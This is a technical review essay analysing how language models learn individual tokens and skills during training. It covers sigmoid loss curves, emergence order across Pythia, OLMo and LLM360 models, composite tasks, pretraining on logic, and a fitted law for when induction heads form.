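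Context length explains some of the variation in learning time that token frequency does not. For each token, Wang and colleagues found the shortest preceding context that gave 90% of the model's full-context performance. Tokens that needed longer contexts were learned later, and this trend continued past 256 tokens of context. The model learned tokens from general web text, books and papers first, then mathematics, and finally worked reasoning and code.

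The distribution of midpoints fits the multiplicative model well, but its heavy tail doesn't favor that model over the quantization hypothesis. If skill frequencies follow a power law with exponent α + 1 and each skill's midpoint is proportional to one over its frequency, then the share of tokens with midpoint m falls as m to the power −1 − α/(α + 1). For α = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues estimated from Pythia, the exponent is about −1.08. The quantization hypothesis gives the same exponent if learning times are also proportional to one over frequency.

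### Why the total says little about shape

When the learning times follow a power law, the shape of the pulse hardly affects the total, so an R² of 0.98 for the reconstruction does not confirm the sigmoid.

If the exponent is −1.08 and the shared pulse has a standard deviation equal to a tenth of the training time so far, replacing the pulse with an instant drop would change the total rate by only about 1%. A rectangular pulse or a bell curve with the same standard deviation would reproduce the total about as well as the logistic pulse. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the exact shape of the pulse is secondary.

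The total can't reveal whether all pulses are equally wide, either. In the multiplicative model, a token with midpoint m has a pulse of the form (1/m) h(t/m), where h is a fixed shape, so later pulses are wider and lower. Adding these up over a power-law distribution of midpoints with exponent −γ gives

∫ m^(−γ) (1/m) h(t/m) dm = t^(−γ) ∫ u^(γ−1) h(u) du

Because the second integral is a constant, pulses that stretch in proportion to their midpoints produce exactly the same power law in t as pulses of fixed, very small width. The two totals differ only by that constant, which is within about 2% of 1 when the starting strength is 1% of the target and γ is between 1 and 2. The match is less exact near the ends of a run, but over most of training, a reconstruction that assumes one shared pulse could succeed even if every token followed the width prediction.

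The reconstruction does support a wide spread of learning times. If all tokens had followed the same power law from the first step, the fitted midpoints would have bunched together early in training, and copies of one narrow pulse could not have reproduced the long tail of the loss. Several theories also predict this spread. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, for example, studies a solvable model with a hierarchy of features and proves that each feature becomes recoverable at a sharp threshold. Together, these thresholds also produce a power law, without logistic curves.

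### Does the width grow with the midpoint?

For the multiplicative model, the claim that all tokens share one pulse is more interesting than the quality of the reconstruction. In the formula above, g depends only on t − m, the number of steps before or after the midpoint, so every token's drop takes the same number of steps whenever it happens. But the width prediction requires that number to grow in proportion to the midpoint.

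This test doesn't require knowing how often a skill occurs, because the rate r cancels out of the ratio between width and midpoint. The choice of measure also doesn't matter much, because if loss is any fixed function of relative skill strength, stretching the strength curve in time stretches the loss curve by the same factor.

The learning rate in the main run also followed a convenient schedule, rising over the first tenth of training and then staying constant. If the rise was linear, the running total of the learning rate stays 15 billion tokens behind the token count after that. The table shows the resulting widths, in billions of training tokens, for tokens that start at 1% of their target strength. The last column gives the height of each pulse in the multiplicative model relative to the first token's, assuming equal drops.

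| Midpoint | Width in the multiplicative model | Width with one shared pulse | Height in the multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 43 | 43 | 1 |
| 100 | 81 | 43 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 129 | 43 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 177 | 43 | 0.24 |

(The 43 in the third column is there only for comparison. The two models could equally be matched at another point.)

A fourfold difference in width should be easy to see. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, plotted the average pulse for each group, and report that the shapes are highly similar. Taken at face value, this result contradicts the width prediction.

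Differences in starting strength could not explain this, because a weaker start delays the midpoint only logarithmically. If the first and last tokens in the table had the same width, and the first started at 1% of its target, the last would have to start at about six billionths of its target. Starting strengths probably vary, but hardly by that much.

Dependence between skills is a better explanation. If a model can't begin to learn one pattern until it has learned another, the second pattern could start late and still rise quickly, because its midpoint would include a long wait unrelated to its own rate. Wang and colleagues similarly treat a token's learning time as the time at which the model acquires the last pattern needed to predict it. Unlike waiting for a prerequisite, that rule alone wouldn't keep late pulses narrow, because in the multiplicative model the last pattern would usually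 be a rare one with a wide curve. If skills do depend on prerequisites, the multiplicative equation might still describe each rise once it begins, but the independence prediction would fail.

One reason to doubt that the widths are really equal is that an average pulse mostly reflects the sharpest tokens in its group. Suppose half the tokens in a group have a width of 1 and half have a width of 10, with equal drops. The narrow pulses are ten times higher, so they contribute ten elevenths of the average pulse's height at the center. If the wide half became twice as wide in later groups, that height would fall by less than 5%. The forty averages could therefore be similar even if the widths of the slower tokens changed considerably.

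The end of training can also bias the fits. In the multiplicative model, a token whose midpoint comes after about 208 billion tokens hasn't completed 90% of its drop when the run ends at 300 billion. If the fit places the final plateau near the last measured loss, it will underestimate the drop, put the midpoint too early and make the pulse too narrow. This bias affects only late tokens and makes them look more like early ones.

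Noise could have a similar effect at any time in training. A token's loss fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint, and a four-parameter curve can end up fitting one large jump. The fitted width then reflects the spacing of the checkpoints, so if they are evenly spaced, it will be about the same throughout training.

A plot of fitted sharpness against learning time for single tokens of real text would help test the width prediction, which implies a line with slope −1 on logarithmic axes once the time axis is corrected for warm-up. Wang and colleagues provide such a plot only for an artificial arithmetic task. For real text, they report that sharpness varies little by subject, between 0.84 and 1.14 times the median. Since code is learned later than books on average, a strong link between sharpness and learning time should make the curves for code less sharp. But every subject contains both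 early and late tokens, so the link would appear weaker in averages by subject.

### Arithmetic with a known difficulty

The artificial task is arithmetic modulo 23, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 20 + 5 equals 2. Each example is an expression of length 1 to 10 made of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The team trained a small transformer for 400,000 steps on only the final answers. This gives much cleaner curves than real text.

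The model learned short expressions first and long ones last. All ten lengths were equally common, so frequency can't explain this order. A model that can work out an expression of length 8 can probably do the shorter ones too, so the result looks like another case of skills that build on each other.

Neither the size of the drop nor its sharpness showed a strong trend with learning time. The similar sizes were close to guaranteed, because the loss is about 4.5 bits for a guess among 23 answers and almost zero for a known answer. But under the width prediction, a tenfold difference in learning time should bring a tenfold difference in sharpness. The lack of a strong trend in sharpness is more direct evidence against that prediction than the grouped pulses from real text, though it comes from a task whose difficulty levels are nested by design.

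Wang and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which finds the few basic shapes from which a set of curves can be built, to measure how similar the aligned pulses are. One shape accounted for 86.3% of the pulses' energy (the sum of their squared heights), and two accounted for 94.8%. They take this as evidence of a shared pulse, but the decomposition can't rule out the stretching that the multiplicative model predicts, because pulses of very different widths can produce similar numbers. For ten bell curves of equal area, with whole-number widths from 1 to 10, one shape accounts for about 82% of the energy and two for about 97%.

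To check whether the order of learning depends on the training mixture, the researchers trained a second model on data in which an expression's frequency fell with the square of its length. Of 10,000 test examples, 5,955 had a measurable learning time in both models. They ranked these examples by learning time in each model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. The order was less stable among examples learned late.

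This is a fairly weak test because the new mixture reinforced the existing order, making the longest expressions about 15 times rarer and the shortest ones more common. A mixture dominated by long expressions would show whether frequency can reverse that order.

### Changing the data to change the learning times

If learning times show what a model is about to learn, they should help choose its next training data. Wang and colleagues first tested this on real text. They trained a small mixture-of-experts model, fitted curves to a billion tokens from a pool of candidate training data, and scored each text sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from the step-2,000 checkpoint with more of the highest-scoring samples and fewer of the lowest-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

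The result shows that the timing information is useful, but not that the sigmoid is needed to get it. Subtracting a sample's loss at step 3,800 from its loss at step 2,000 would probably give much the same ranking without any curve fitting. The gain also covers only a short stretch of one small model's training. The new mixture lowered the training loss faster at first but raised the level at which the loss would eventually settle.

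The arithmetic task allowed larger interventions. The team divided the examples into 100 groups by learning time and resumed training from three checkpoints. In each resumed run, they took 10 percentage points of the training data away from examples the model had already learned and gave them to a single group. Later checkpoints benefited most from groups learned later. At step 100,000 the most useful were groups 25 to 30, which the original run learned at around that point or soon after, and at step 300,000 they were groups 70 to 90. Examples that the original run learned much earlier or much later than the checkpoint brought little benefit.

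To find out which data the model could do without, they also replaced some answers with random wrong ones. Changing the answers to examples that the model had not yet learned, and would not learn by the end of the original run, made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps. Changing the answers to early examples made the model forget some of what it knew, but its loss then fell at about the same rate as before.

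With the best-placed extra data, the model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast from step 100,000, 3.4 times as fast from step 200,000 and 5.6 times as fast from step 300,000. According to the fitted curves, the speedup came from earlier learning times among test examples learned both with and without the extra data. The heights of their pulses stayed about the same on average.

This result is harder to reconcile with the multiplicative model than the comparison between early and late tokens. In that model, raising a skill's frequency raises its rate r, which makes the midpoint earlier and the pulse higher. An average bin holds at most 1% of the examples, so adding 10 percentage points would make the examples in it at least eleven times as common, and their pulses should have become much higher.

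Most test examples fell outside the chosen group, so their frequency didn't change and the model wouldn't predict that they'd be learned earlier. The simplest explanation is that practice on some expressions helped with others, contrary to the independence prediction. This explanation wouldn't hold if the checkpoints were too far apart to resolve the pulses, since a pulse that already looks as narrow as the spacing allows can't look any narrower.

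### Losses that rise while others fall

The picture of tokens dropping one after another also leaves out a lot of movement in the opposite direction. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far the changes in single-token losses cancel out. They trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters with a setup adapted from OLMo and compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. Their measure is

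D = 1 − |sum of all changes| / (sum of the sizes of all changes)

D is 0 if every token's loss falls, and it approaches 1 when rises and falls nearly balance. Early in training, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, loss falls by 75 bits on some tokens for every 25 bits it rises on others. At 0.95, it falls by 52.5 bits for every 47.5 bits it rises.

D rose as the decline in average loss slowed sharply, around step 5,000 to 6,000 in most of these models. Over the same period, the average size of a token's change fell from 0.75 to 0.5. Mircea and colleagues calculate that the smaller changes slowed progress by a factor of 1.5 and the cancellation by a factor of 10. They think the model reaches a state where it can't improve on some examples without getting worse on others.

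This is compatible with the account of Wang and colleagues, in which progress slows because fewer tokens are in the middle of their drop, if losses also fluctuate in the background. As lasting drops became rarer, fluctuations that went up and down equally and stayed about the same size would keep the average size of a change from shrinking much. D would then climb toward 1, even if no token's progress came at another's expense.

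Mircea and colleagues also found that the gradients of different tokens became more opposed as the slowdown began, which is further evidence of real conflict. But they found less cancellation over longer intervals, so some of the movement is temporary.

Late in training, net progress is the small difference between a large total improvement on some tokens and a large total decline on others. This matters for fitted sigmoids because the shared pulse g averages over both groups, so we can infer little from its smooth shape about how a typical late token behaves.

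### Other models

Wang and colleagues used their own models and data, and say they could not cover more model families because of the cost of frequent checkpoints and repeated training runs. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, the closest comparison on a public design, recorded the loss on each validation token across checkpoints of OLMo 2 models trained on several different amounts of data. Its individual curves were less tidy than those of Wang and colleagues. They were noisy and varied, with no obvious common form, and power laws described a substantial fraction of them well. The average became a clean power law only after enough tokens were included.

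Both studies conclude that the smooth average hides very uneven learning in single tokens. They disagree about whether single-token curves have a common shape, which may be partly because they fitted different functions. One team could read a curve that drops early and then drifts slowly downward as a power law, while the other could read it as a sigmoid with a noisy plateau. Testing both functions on held-out checkpoints would show which describes the tokens better.

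Pythia has enough checkpoints to repeat the analysis if researchers use most of them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks the part of a model that turns its internal state into token predictions, uses 32 checkpoints per model. For Pythia, 20 of them come before step 10,000 and only eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. This selection is well suited to fast early changes, but the gaps late in training average nearly 14,000 steps, so a narrow pulse could fall entirely between two checkpoints.

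The repetition could also compare the two kinds of shared pulse. Pulses of equal width line up when shifted by their midpoints on an axis showing the running total of the learning rate, while the multiplicative model's pulses line up on the logarithm of that axis. A researcher could keep only the tokens whose drop is complete before training ends, align them both ways, and see which alignment leaves less variation between early and late tokens.

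## Ninety-one short tasks across Pythia, OLMo and LLM360

A fitted token curve shows when a model's prediction improved, but not which skill improved it. Short tasks are easier to interpret because whoever writes a task decides which skills it requires. Researchers can also build a task out of simpler ones and check whether a model learns the simpler ones first.

The implicit curriculum hypothesis, proposed in April 2026, holds that language models learn skills in a stable order, even though nobody sorts their training text from easy to hard, and that they learn a composite skill after the skills it combines. It was tested with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones on checkpoints of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: four sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 7B, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal (also called CrystalCoder).

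The simple tasks cover word forms, translation, arithmetic, logic, reading and manipulating letters, and some come from a kit of cognitive tests for people. In one task, the model must turn "run" into "running". In another, it reads that Alice gave five apples to Bob and must name the person who received them. Composite tasks chain such operations. In one, the model must translate "bonjour" into English and put it in capitals to get "HELLO". In a harder one, it must spell the plural of "child" backwards. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

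### Threshold times instead of fitted curves

Many of the learning curves were too noisy or irregular to fit, so the team defined a task's emergence point as the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passes a fixed threshold. This threshold is above chance for every task.

Some of the irregularity must come from the tests, because many tasks have only 10 to 30 questions. With 20 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfectly logistic rise would look jagged. The translation and word-form tasks are much better candidates for fitting, with 165 to 179 questions each and a standard error below 4 points. The team also noticed instabilities in Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, which more questions would not remove.

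Exact matching also changes the shape of a curve. Suppose an answer is four tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. When that probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on the whole answer rises from 24% to 66%. The task's curve therefore stays low for longer than the underlying skill does and then climbs more steeply.

The stated spacing of the checkpoints is also inconsistent. The team describes about 20 checkpoints per model, 20 billion tokens apart, over the first trillion tokens of training, but covering a trillion tokens at that spacing would require 50 checkpoints. The count and spacing fit Pythia better, since its whole run of 300 billion tokens has room for 15 checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart.

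In the multiplicative model, at a constant learning rate, a skill with its midpoint at 100 billion tokens rises over about 96 billion. Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart put about five points on that rise, but checkpoints 50 billion apart put only about two, too few to check its shape. These results don't test the predicted shape in any case, because a threshold time discards the shape. The irregular curves are also weak evidence against the prediction, because many of them are based on few questions.

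### A similar order in ten models

Every model learned early to copy a string and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. A long tail of harder tasks, many of them composite, emerged last.

To compare two models, the team ranked the tasks by emergence point in each and calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64, between Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B, to 0.93.

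The team counts nine models in its text, but its table of correlations has ten, the number needed for 45 pairs. The extra model is Pythia 2.8B, which appears in the main table but not in the supplementary comparisons (36 pairs) or the curve predictions described below. The miscount doesn't affect the reported average, which matches the average from the ten-model table.

Two models can learn tasks in the same order at different speeds. If one model learned every task in half as many tokens as the other, their rank correlation would still be 1. A shared order also doesn't test the frequency prediction. Testing that would require counting how often the training text calls for each skill. Those counts would be hard to define, because a model gets practice with plurals whenever one comes up in ordinary text but rarely sees a list of singular words paired with their plurals.

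Tasks that models never learned may also account for much of the correlation. For each pair of models, the supplementary tables compare the same number of tasks whether the threshold is 50% accuracy, 80% accuracy or a fraction of the model's own best score. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B are compared on 96 tasks, including spelling translated words backwards, and the smaller model is very unlikely to have reached 80% on all of them. The tasks it failed must therefore be included in the ranking, presumably tied for last.

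Ties of this kind can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose two models each learn the same 40 tasks out of 100, in unrelated orders, and the other 60 tie for last in both. The rank correlation is then about 0.92. This reflects real agreement on which tasks the models learned, but not on the order in which they learned them. A correlation restricted to tasks that both models learned would measure agreement on order directly.

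### Thresholds relative to the best score

The agreement between models falls sharply when the team defines emergence as reaching a fraction of the model's best score on the task, rather than a fixed accuracy.

| Threshold | Average correlation over 36 pairs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
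| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The team's explanation is that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early even if it performs poorly on the task. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers, in billions of training tokens.

| Task | Model | Best score | Passes half its best | Passes 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a letter | Small | 96% | 40 | 42 |
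| Capitalize a letter | Large | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Spell a plural backwards | Small | 4% | 20 | Never |
| Spell a plural backwards | Large | 80% | 500 | 600 |

With a threshold of 50% accuracy, both models learned to capitalize a letter before they learned to spell plurals backwards. The relative measure gives the same order for the large model but the opposite order for the small one. However, the small model's early "emergence" on backwards plurals is only a rise to 2%, which could be a few lucky answers.

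The correlations for individual pairs fit this account. Between Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, the correlation hardly changes, from 0.91 with a threshold of 50% accuracy to 0.87 with a threshold of half the best score. Between Pythia 1.4B and the much stronger OLMo 2 13B, it drops from 0.72 to 0.09. Ties probably contribute too. Tasks that a model fails have no emergence point under an absolute threshold, so they are tied. Under a relative threshold, each of them gets its own emergence point if the model has answered anything correctly, which replaces the ties with noise.

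The midpoint of a fitted sigmoid is a relative threshold because it marks half of the curve's own rise, so comparing midpoints across models has the same problem. If one model levels off at 30% on a task and another at 90%, their midpoints mark different levels of competence, and if a curve never clearly rises, its midpoint reflects noise. In the multiplicative model, neither problem can arise for a skill that both models acquire, because the skill's strength always approaches the same target. For real models, researchers should compare midpoints only on tasks where both curves rise clearly and reach similar upper levels, and should report those levels too.

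### A different data mixture

Amber and Crystal are the same size but were trained on very different text. Liu and colleagues shuffled Amber's training data, so code made up about 23% of the text throughout. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal*, describe training Crystal in two phases, first on 345 billion tokens containing about 5% code and then on 927 billion containing 63%.

By the end of its first phase, Crystal had trained on about 17 billion tokens of code, while Amber had trained on about 80 billion at the same point. By a trillion tokens, Crystal had trained on more code than Amber, about 430 billion tokens to 230 billion. Even so, the correlation between their emergence orders was 0.87, which is above the average for all pairs.

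The multiplicative model would predict much the same agreement, so this result is weak evidence that the order doesn't depend on the data. Adding code to the mixture makes every language skill rarer by the same factor. When Crystal's share of ordinary text fell from 95% to 37%, all skills practiced only in ordinary text should have slowed to about 39% of their previous rate, which changes their timing but not their order. Only skills that code exercises more than prose does should move relative to the rest. Changing the case of letters and tracking the value of X might be two such skills. Comparing these tasks with translation in the two models would reveal more than a correlation over all tasks.

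Amber and Crystal aren't a controlled experiment either. Crystal's warm-up lasted only 86 steps, compared with Amber's 2,000, and its learning rate followed a different schedule. Amber's order agreed slightly better with Pythia 12B's (0.90) than with Crystal's, even though Pythia 12B comes from another project and has nearly twice as many parameters.

The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.91 when the threshold was 50% accuracy, but only 0.49 under the relative threshold of half the best score. A difference in size can't explain this drop. One possible cause is Crystal's change of data. With five solved examples in the prompt, its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 26% at the end of the first phase to 48% at the end of the second. If a task's best score keeps rising late in training, the relative threshold rises too, and the model passes it later.

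Tao and colleagues also saw performance dip slightly when the mixture changed and then recover quickly. A single logistic curve shouldn't be fitted across such a change, even if the multiplicative model is correct, because the skill's frequency p jumps and the rate r jumps with it. They put prose first because they thought a model needs to master natural language before it can handle code. If so, that would contradict the independence prediction, but they had no comparison run with the order reversed, so Crystal's training doesn't test it.

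### Model size

The three OLMo 2 models give a rough view of the effect of size. The 7B and 13B models had very similar orders, with a correlation of 0.93. The 1B model's order agreed less well with theirs, at 0.80 with the 7B model and 0.72 with the 13B. It agreed most closely with that of Pythia 1.4B, at 0.92, even though the two models come from different developers and were trained on different text.

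Similar size therefore seems to matter more here than similar data, but the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, the correlation between the 1B and 7B models (0.89) was slightly higher than that between the 7B and 13B models (0.87). With a threshold of 80% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row, the 1B model's correlations with the other two fell to 0.72, while the correlation between the two larger models rose to 0.93. The 1B model may reach 50% on some tasks in the usual order but level off before 80%, which would move those tasks to the end of its ranking.

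This pattern is compatible with the size prediction's claim that smaller models lack some skills. Rank correlations can't test its other claim, which is about timing. Researchers could test that claim by comparing emergence points, measured in tokens, on each task where all three models reach similar final scores.

### Composite tasks and their parts

Under the hypothesis, a composite task should emerge after its parts. In 54 of the team's 76 comparisons between a composite task and its components, the composite emerged no earlier than any component. In 19, it emerged before one component, which the team calls a weak inversion. In three, it emerged before both, which the team calls a strong inversion.

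There are twice as many comparisons (76) as composite tasks that the team lists, so the comparisons must include repeats or additional tasks. Additional tasks are plausible because the supplementary correlations cover up to 107 tasks for a pair of models, more than the 91 in the main suite. If the 76 comparisons repeat tasks, they carry less information than 76 separate ones would.

If the composite and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last, in the middle and first equally often, about 25 times each. The observed counts of 54, 19 and 3 are far from that. However, "no earlier than" counts ties as successes, and ties must be common when dozens of tasks share about 20 checkpoints.

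Even without ties, the order of emergence can't show that learning the parts helps a model learn the whole. Suppose two skills have their midpoints at 100 billion tokens and follow the multiplicative model, with accuracy equal to relative strength and a start at 1% of the target. Each reaches 80% accuracy at about 130 billion tokens. If their errors are independent, accuracy on a composite task that requires both skills is the product of their accuracies, so it is 64% at that point and reaches 80% at about 146 billion tokens. The model reaches 80% on the composite later because the composite is harder to get right, and neither skill has affected how the model learned the other.

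A stricter test would compare the composite's curve with the product of its parts' curves. If the composite's accuracy followed the product, the model would not need to learn separately how to combine the skills. If it stayed well below the product for a long stretch of training, the model would have to learn the combination separately. That would count against the independence prediction if this learning began only after the model had learned the parts.

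If a composite required both of its parts, a model could not be more accurate on it than on either part, apart from noise. An inversion therefore suggests that the composite doesn't need the part as the team tested it. Some composites have an obvious shortcut. One asks for the last letter of "Afghanistan" spelled backwards, which is the first letter of "Afghanistan", so a model could answer it long before it could reverse a word.

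All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The listed example of the simple task asks for the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. Finding the first letter of a whole sentence may be harder, because the model also has to choose the right word. In that case, the models learned the composites first because the supposed component was a different, harder task.

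### Predicting a composite task's curve

The team also looked for the curriculum in the models' internal activity. For each task, they built a function vector, a list of numbers that summarizes this activity while the model does the task correctly. For most models, they took the activity from a single layer. Earlier research had found that inserting such a vector into a model can make it perform the task without examples in the prompt, so the vector carries information about the task.

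Tasks with similar function vectors may also have similar learning curves. To test this, the team removed one composite task at a time and used kernel ridge regression to predict its curve from those of the other tasks. This method predicts a curve as a weighted sum of the known curves. The weights depend on the similarity between function vectors, and a penalty keeps them from growing too large.

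For 26 composite tasks, R² ranged from 0.68 for Crystal and Pythia 410M to 0.84 for OLMo 2 13B, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. One of the best predictions in OLMo 2 7B was for translating a French word into English capitals, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 points. For translating an English word into French capitals, R² was only 0.51.

When the team allowed only simple tasks as references, the average error over nine models rose from about 10 points to 24. R² fell much less, and in two models it rose. For OLMo 2 13B, R² rose from 0.84 to 0.86 while the average error rose from 9.9 points to 24.2.

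Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, and an average error of 0.242 limits an ordinary R² to about 0.77. The reported value is therefore more likely a squared correlation, which is unaffected by whether a predicted curve is too high or too low overall. If so, the simple tasks predict roughly when a composite's curve rises but not how high it goes.

Part of that error may arise because a weighted sum can't reproduce a product across a whole curve. If both parts of a task are at 50%, averaging their curves predicts 50%, while multiplying them predicts 25%. The larger error therefore doesn't prove that models need extra training to combine skills. Other composites are better references because their curves already reflect the same kind of product. For instance, the curve for translating a word into lowercase English probably looks much like the curve for translating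 it into capitals.

The team suggests using the method to monitor training, but it can't yet forecast learning because it predicts a missing curve from other curves over the same stretch of the same run. The function vectors also come only from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do a task before the method can predict its learning curve for that task.

### Training on formal logic first

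In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (August 2026) later reused the task suite on models with 254 million parameters. Before giving one model any ordinary text, they trained it on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A program generated the derivations by working backwards from a conclusion through a library of 247 rules, and the model learned to predict the next line.

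They then replaced only the parts of the network tied to logical symbols (the token embeddings and the output layer) and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained three other models on the same text. One had no earlier training, one had first learned to continue strings of nested brackets, and one had first learned simple procedures such as sorting.

Only 17 of the suite's 130 tasks had a clean emergence point, meaning at least one of the four models reached 80% accuracy. (An appendix describes the 17 as the tasks "without" such a point, presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the rest of the paper.) The other 113 were too hard for models this small, which supports the suspicion that many tasks in the comparison of ten models never emerged in the weakest ones.

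The order of emergence changed somewhat, but not clearly by more than chance. The order in the model with no earlier training had a correlation of 0.80 with the order in the logic model, 0.80 with the bracket model and 0.77 with the procedure model. Across all pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.56 (logic and bracket) to 0.90 (logic and procedure). Each correlation uses only 10 to 15 tasks, apparently those that both models learned, so ties among failed tasks don't inflate it. But with 14 tasks, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9. Each kind of training also had only one full run, so nobody knows how much the order would change with the random seed alone.

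Earlier training had a larger effect on speed and final scores. The logic model finished with an average accuracy of 87.4% on the 17 tasks, compared with 80.3% for the bracket model, 77.3% for the model with no earlier training and 76.8% for the procedure model. Cheng and colleagues also report that the logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the model with no earlier training. Since the model with no earlier training finished below 80%, either its average reached 80% and later fell, or the comparison uses some other reference point.

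The small size of some tasks makes these averages fragile. One of the 17 tasks has a single question, so if all tasks count equally, that answer alone moves the average by almost 6 points. Two others have six questions each, with true-or-false answers in the examples given. A model that guessed would pass the threshold, by getting at least five of six right, at about 11% of checkpoints. Four of the six composite tasks only require picking out a first letter, sometimes with a change of case. For example, the first letter of the plural of "child" is also the first letter of "child".

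The models differed less on broader measures. All four reached about 80% on BLiMP, a minimal-pair test of English grammar, within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then barely improved. The logic model's final perplexity on held-out text was only about 1% lower than that of the model with no earlier training.

If the gains on the short tasks hold up with more seeds and questions, they will be stronger evidence against the independence prediction than the order of composite tasks is. All four models read the same web text, so each language skill was equally frequent for all of them. A multiplicative model could describe the logic model's lead by giving every skill the same stronger start, which would bring all the midpoints forward without changing their order. But its equations give practice in logic no way to improve a model's grasp of English plurals, because each skill's parameters appear only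 in its own part of the loss.

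## Induction heads: a takeoff predicted from batch and context size

For induction heads, researchers know which parts of the network perform the computation and can measure those parts directly, whereas they had to guess which skills an answer to the short tasks requires.

A transformer uses context through its attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the tokens before it, then copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. An induction head is an attention head that has learned to continue repeated sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B ?, where a model with an induction head predicts C because C followed B earlier. An untrained or barely trained model gains nothing from the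 first A B.

This takes two heads in successive layers. The first, a previous-token head, attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries a record of B. The second, the induction head, attends to the token whose record matches the current token, B. That token is C, and the head makes C more likely as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the mechanism to three trainable numbers in a simplified transformer, one for each head and one for passing the result to the output. The full mechanism needs all three, much as skill strength in the multiplicative model needs both of its factors.

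Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured such heads with a prefix-matching score. In a common version of the test, the model reads 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The token at position 60 is then the same as the one at position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11. The score is the average weight that a head gives to the right token:

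score = (1/n) Σ attention from position i to position i − n + 1

Here n is 50 and the sum runs over the second copy. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Knowledge of English doesn't help because the tokens are random.

Induction heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models and earlier in Pythia. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared the attention that Pythia 1B's strongest induction head gives to the right token with the attention it gives elsewhere. The ratio was 0.2 at step 256, 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, the model's best head had a ratio of 125. Most of the rise therefore fell between steps 512 and 1,000, or about 1.1 billion and 2.1 billion tokens. The first checkpoint of the OLMo model in the same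 study is at 2 billion tokens, when a rise with the same timing would have been nearly over.

Pythia's released checkpoints are too far apart to show the shape of the rise, so Lee, Smith and colleagues retrained the 14-million-parameter model for *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) and saved it every 100 steps.

### The law

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether they could predict, before training a model, when the rise would start. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences per training step, from 4 to 512, and the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence, from 4 to 2,048. Most of their models had 50 million parameters and two layers, normally the minimum for an induction head, but they also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters in seven settings each. They trained every model on 1 billion tokens of English web text and saved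 30 checkpoints per run, starting at 250,000 tokens. They also included six public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

For each run, they fitted three straight segments to the best head's score, covering the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and took the first knot as the emergence point. On a logistic curve that starts at 1% of its target, the tangent at the steepest point reaches zero at 2.6/r, close to the takeoff time of 2.4/r, so the knot is a reasonable approximation of takeoff. Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads, which left 35 models.

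A regression on the logarithms gave the number of steps U at emergence:

U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Each step processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens N at emergence is

N = exp(13.26) × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant exp(13.26) is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the steps needed by 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. Neither the number of steps nor the number of tokens alone determines when induction heads emerge. In the multiplicative model, by contrast, batch size does not affect the number of steps.

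All the Pythia models use B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. B^0.63 is about 79 and C^0.38 about 18, so the law gives roughly 0.82 billion tokens. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, that is about 390 steps, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Xu's measurements agree, since the head in Pythia 1B showed no preference for the right token at step 256 and a slight one at step 512. But this isn't an independent prediction, because the regression included six Pythia models. The estimate could also be off by about 30% in either direction and still fall between the two checkpoints.

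### How well the law fits

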